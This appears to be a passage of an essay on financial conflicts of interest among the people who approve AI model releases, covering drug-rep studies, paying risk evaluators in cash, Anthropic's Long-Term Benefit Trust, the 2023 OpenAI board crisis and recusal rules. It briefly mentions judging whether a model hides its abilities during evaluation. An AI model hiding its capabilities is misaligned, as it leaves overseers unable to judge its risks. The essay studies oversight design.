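Removing an influence does not require anyone to notice their own bias. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017) studied 19 American academic medical centres that had restricted visits from drug sales representatives. They compared 2,126 doctors there with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere, before and after the restrictions.

Before the restrictions, the promoted drugs held 19.3% of the market among doctors at these centres. After the restrictions, that share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the other doctors, or about 9% of its earlier level. Prescribing of drugs that companies did not promote in this way rose.

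Stricter policies appear to have worked better. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that banned gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight centres with weaker policies. The centres chose their own policies, so those with strict rules may have differed in other ways. A drop of 1.67 points is also modest. Still, the restrictions worked without requiring any doctor to admit that a salesman had influenced him.

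### Paying risk evaluators in cash

A lab could remove a larger incentive by paying its risk evaluators in cash instead of stock. Anthropic can now afford this, so the usual objection, that young companies need to conserve cash by paying in stock, no longer applies to it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private share sale alongside it. If it employed 60 risk evaluators who each received $600,000 of stock a year (both figures are invented), replacing the stock with cash would cost $36 million a year, or about 0.03% of the $117 billion.

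The organisational problems are harder. A lab would have to decide who counts as an evaluator, even though engineers throughout the company supply evidence. Someone moving from an engineering team to risk evaluation would have to give up future stock, and the best candidates might refuse if the share price was rising quickly. Evaluators would be tempted to return to engineering for the same reason. The lab could offer them a higher salary, but a salary is also a financial stake because they could lose it.

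Existing shares need a separate rule, since a new evaluator may already own a lot of the lab's stock. For comparison, American federal officials commit a crime if they knowingly take part in a matter that affects their own finances, although an exemption allows up to $15,000 of stock in a listed company involved in the matter. Officials who have to sell can postpone capital gains tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds. A lab's staff get no such relief, so the lab might have to compensate them. It should also require evaluators to sell their shares well before their first assessment, since bias can outlast the payment that caused it.

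Paying evaluators in cash would not remove the financial stake of the people above them. A neutral evaluator may rate a risk as moderate, and an executive with billions of dollars in stock can still decide that it is low.

### Trustees without shares

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to giving authority over executives to people with no financial stake in the company. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". They hold a special share that pays them nothing but lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.

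According to Zinner, as of the listing in November 2026, the trust elected four of the seven directors, one of them subject to a further approval. Shareholders elected the other three, and the seven co-founders control that vote through a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder also owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion.

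Anthropic (2026) states that its trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Four of the five trustee seats were filled. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist.

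Trustees can have ties to the company even though they own no stock. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company beforehand, but the prospect of an executive job could give a trustee a stake that a list of shareholdings would not show. A waiting period, like the one proposed for outside reviewers, would deal with this. Stubbs has a weaker tie. Before joining the trust, he helped Harvard secure access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

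Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote but must first notify the board's nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public*, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The gamble is safer because the trustees hold no stock, but trustees whom the founders found congenial, and the successors they choose, may share the founders' outlook.

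Accounts of the trust's power differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), published shortly before the filing, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms the company had not disclosed. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be right, since a veto over a few major corporate changes would not let trustees stop an ordinary model release.

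Others may also be able to override the trust. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, points to a provision that let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trustees. If so, the people with the largest conflict of interest have the final say over a body that was meant to be free of that conflict.

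### The OpenAI board in 2023

Directors can have full legal authority and still fail to make a decision stick. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors behind the decision were the company's chief scientist and three independent directors who, according to OpenAI, held no equity.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but everyone involved knew they could not run the company without its staff.

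OpenAI's employees had money at stake because they had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many were also loyal to Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly, and nobody can say how much each motive contributed. A later review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to Altman's dismissal, so the case is not evidence about a disputed safety decision. It does show that directors who own no stock may still depend on employees who own a lot of it.

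OpenAI has since changed its structure. Stokel-Walker reports that a safety committee within the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces his ties to the business. But the foundation owns 26% of the company, so a delay that lowers the company's value would also reduce the assets of the charity he serves.

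### Who could vote if every stockholder stepped aside

If Anthropic applied the federal judges' rule to its next release, it would recuse anyone who owned even a single share. The table uses the board as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described it six weeks before the listing, when one of the trust's four seats was empty.

| Who | Stock in Anthropic | Current role in a release |
|---|---|---|
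| Dario Amodei, chief executive and director | About 240 million shares | Decides with the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Almost certainly some, as an employee | Decides with the chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei, president and director | About 240 million shares | Oversight through the board |
| Yasmin Razavi, director | Elected by investors | Oversight through the board |
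| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, directors elected by the trust | Not covered by the rule for trustees | Oversight through the board |
| The four trustees | None | Advice, and power to replace the trust's directors |

Both people who now approve releases would have to withdraw, as would Daniela Amodei and probably Razavi. The remaining three directors could vote if they owned no stock, but the filing's promise of financial disinterest covers only the trustees, and listed companies commonly pay outside directors partly in shares. If all three owned shares, only the four trustees would be left. They have no general power to approve a release, and Anthropic's policy calls for their approval only in one special case.

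Strict recusal would therefore leave at most three people to vote, and possibly no one with authority to decide. Judges invented the rule of necessity for a similar situation. Unlike the courts, a company can create unconflicted decision-makers. Anthropic could pay some directors only in cash and give them the decision, since Delaware law lets a board delegate decisions to a committee. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, which according to KSL consists of Narasimhan and Liddell.

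The empty seat also matters because it left the board open to an even split. Under the charter in force in October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the three directors elected by the trust had disagreed with the three elected by shareholders, he would have had the deciding vote. A recusal rule would have to cover tie-breaking and set a deadline for filling the trust's seats.

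### Experts with stock and outsiders without it

Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell is a former White House official. They know a good deal about running large organisations, and Narasimhan's industry has long experience with safety trials. But neither made his career in AI, and they might struggle to judge a disputed finding about whether a model hides its abilities. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

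A lack of expertise can cause more errors than a financial stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert without stock would wrongly approve 10% of dangerous models, an expert with stock 30%, and an outsider without stock 40%. Replacing the expert who holds stock with the outsider would raise the error rate from 30% to 40%, while paying the expert in cash instead of stock would reduce it to 10%. If stock raised the expert's error rate to 50%, the outsider would make fewer errors. Nobody has measured these rates at a lab, so the case for removing the stake and keeping the expert is stronger than the case for replacing the expert with someone who owns no shares.

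Removing an expert's financial stake would leave some of the bias in place. On the drug panels, the strongest association was with having advised the drug's maker, which is a relationship as well as a source of income. A lab's own evaluator who holds no stock in it still has friends and a career there, and may believe the world is safer if the lab stays ahead.

Medical guideline panels can use conflicted experts without giving them the final say. For its 2012 guidelines on preventing blood clots, the American College of Chest Physicians put specialists in research methods who had no important conflicts in charge of each chapter. Experts with industry ties could explain the evidence, but under the plan, those with serious conflicts could not help decide the final recommendations. Guyatt, Akl and colleagues had set out this approach in *The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest*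 (2010).

A lab could do the same. Its own researchers would present the case for a release and answer questions. Then the researchers would leave the room and a few directors paid in cash would vote. The researchers would still choose which results to present and how to describe them, so the directors could pick up their bias without sharing their incentives. To guard against this, the directors would need a second briefing from someone outside the lab who had seen the same files.
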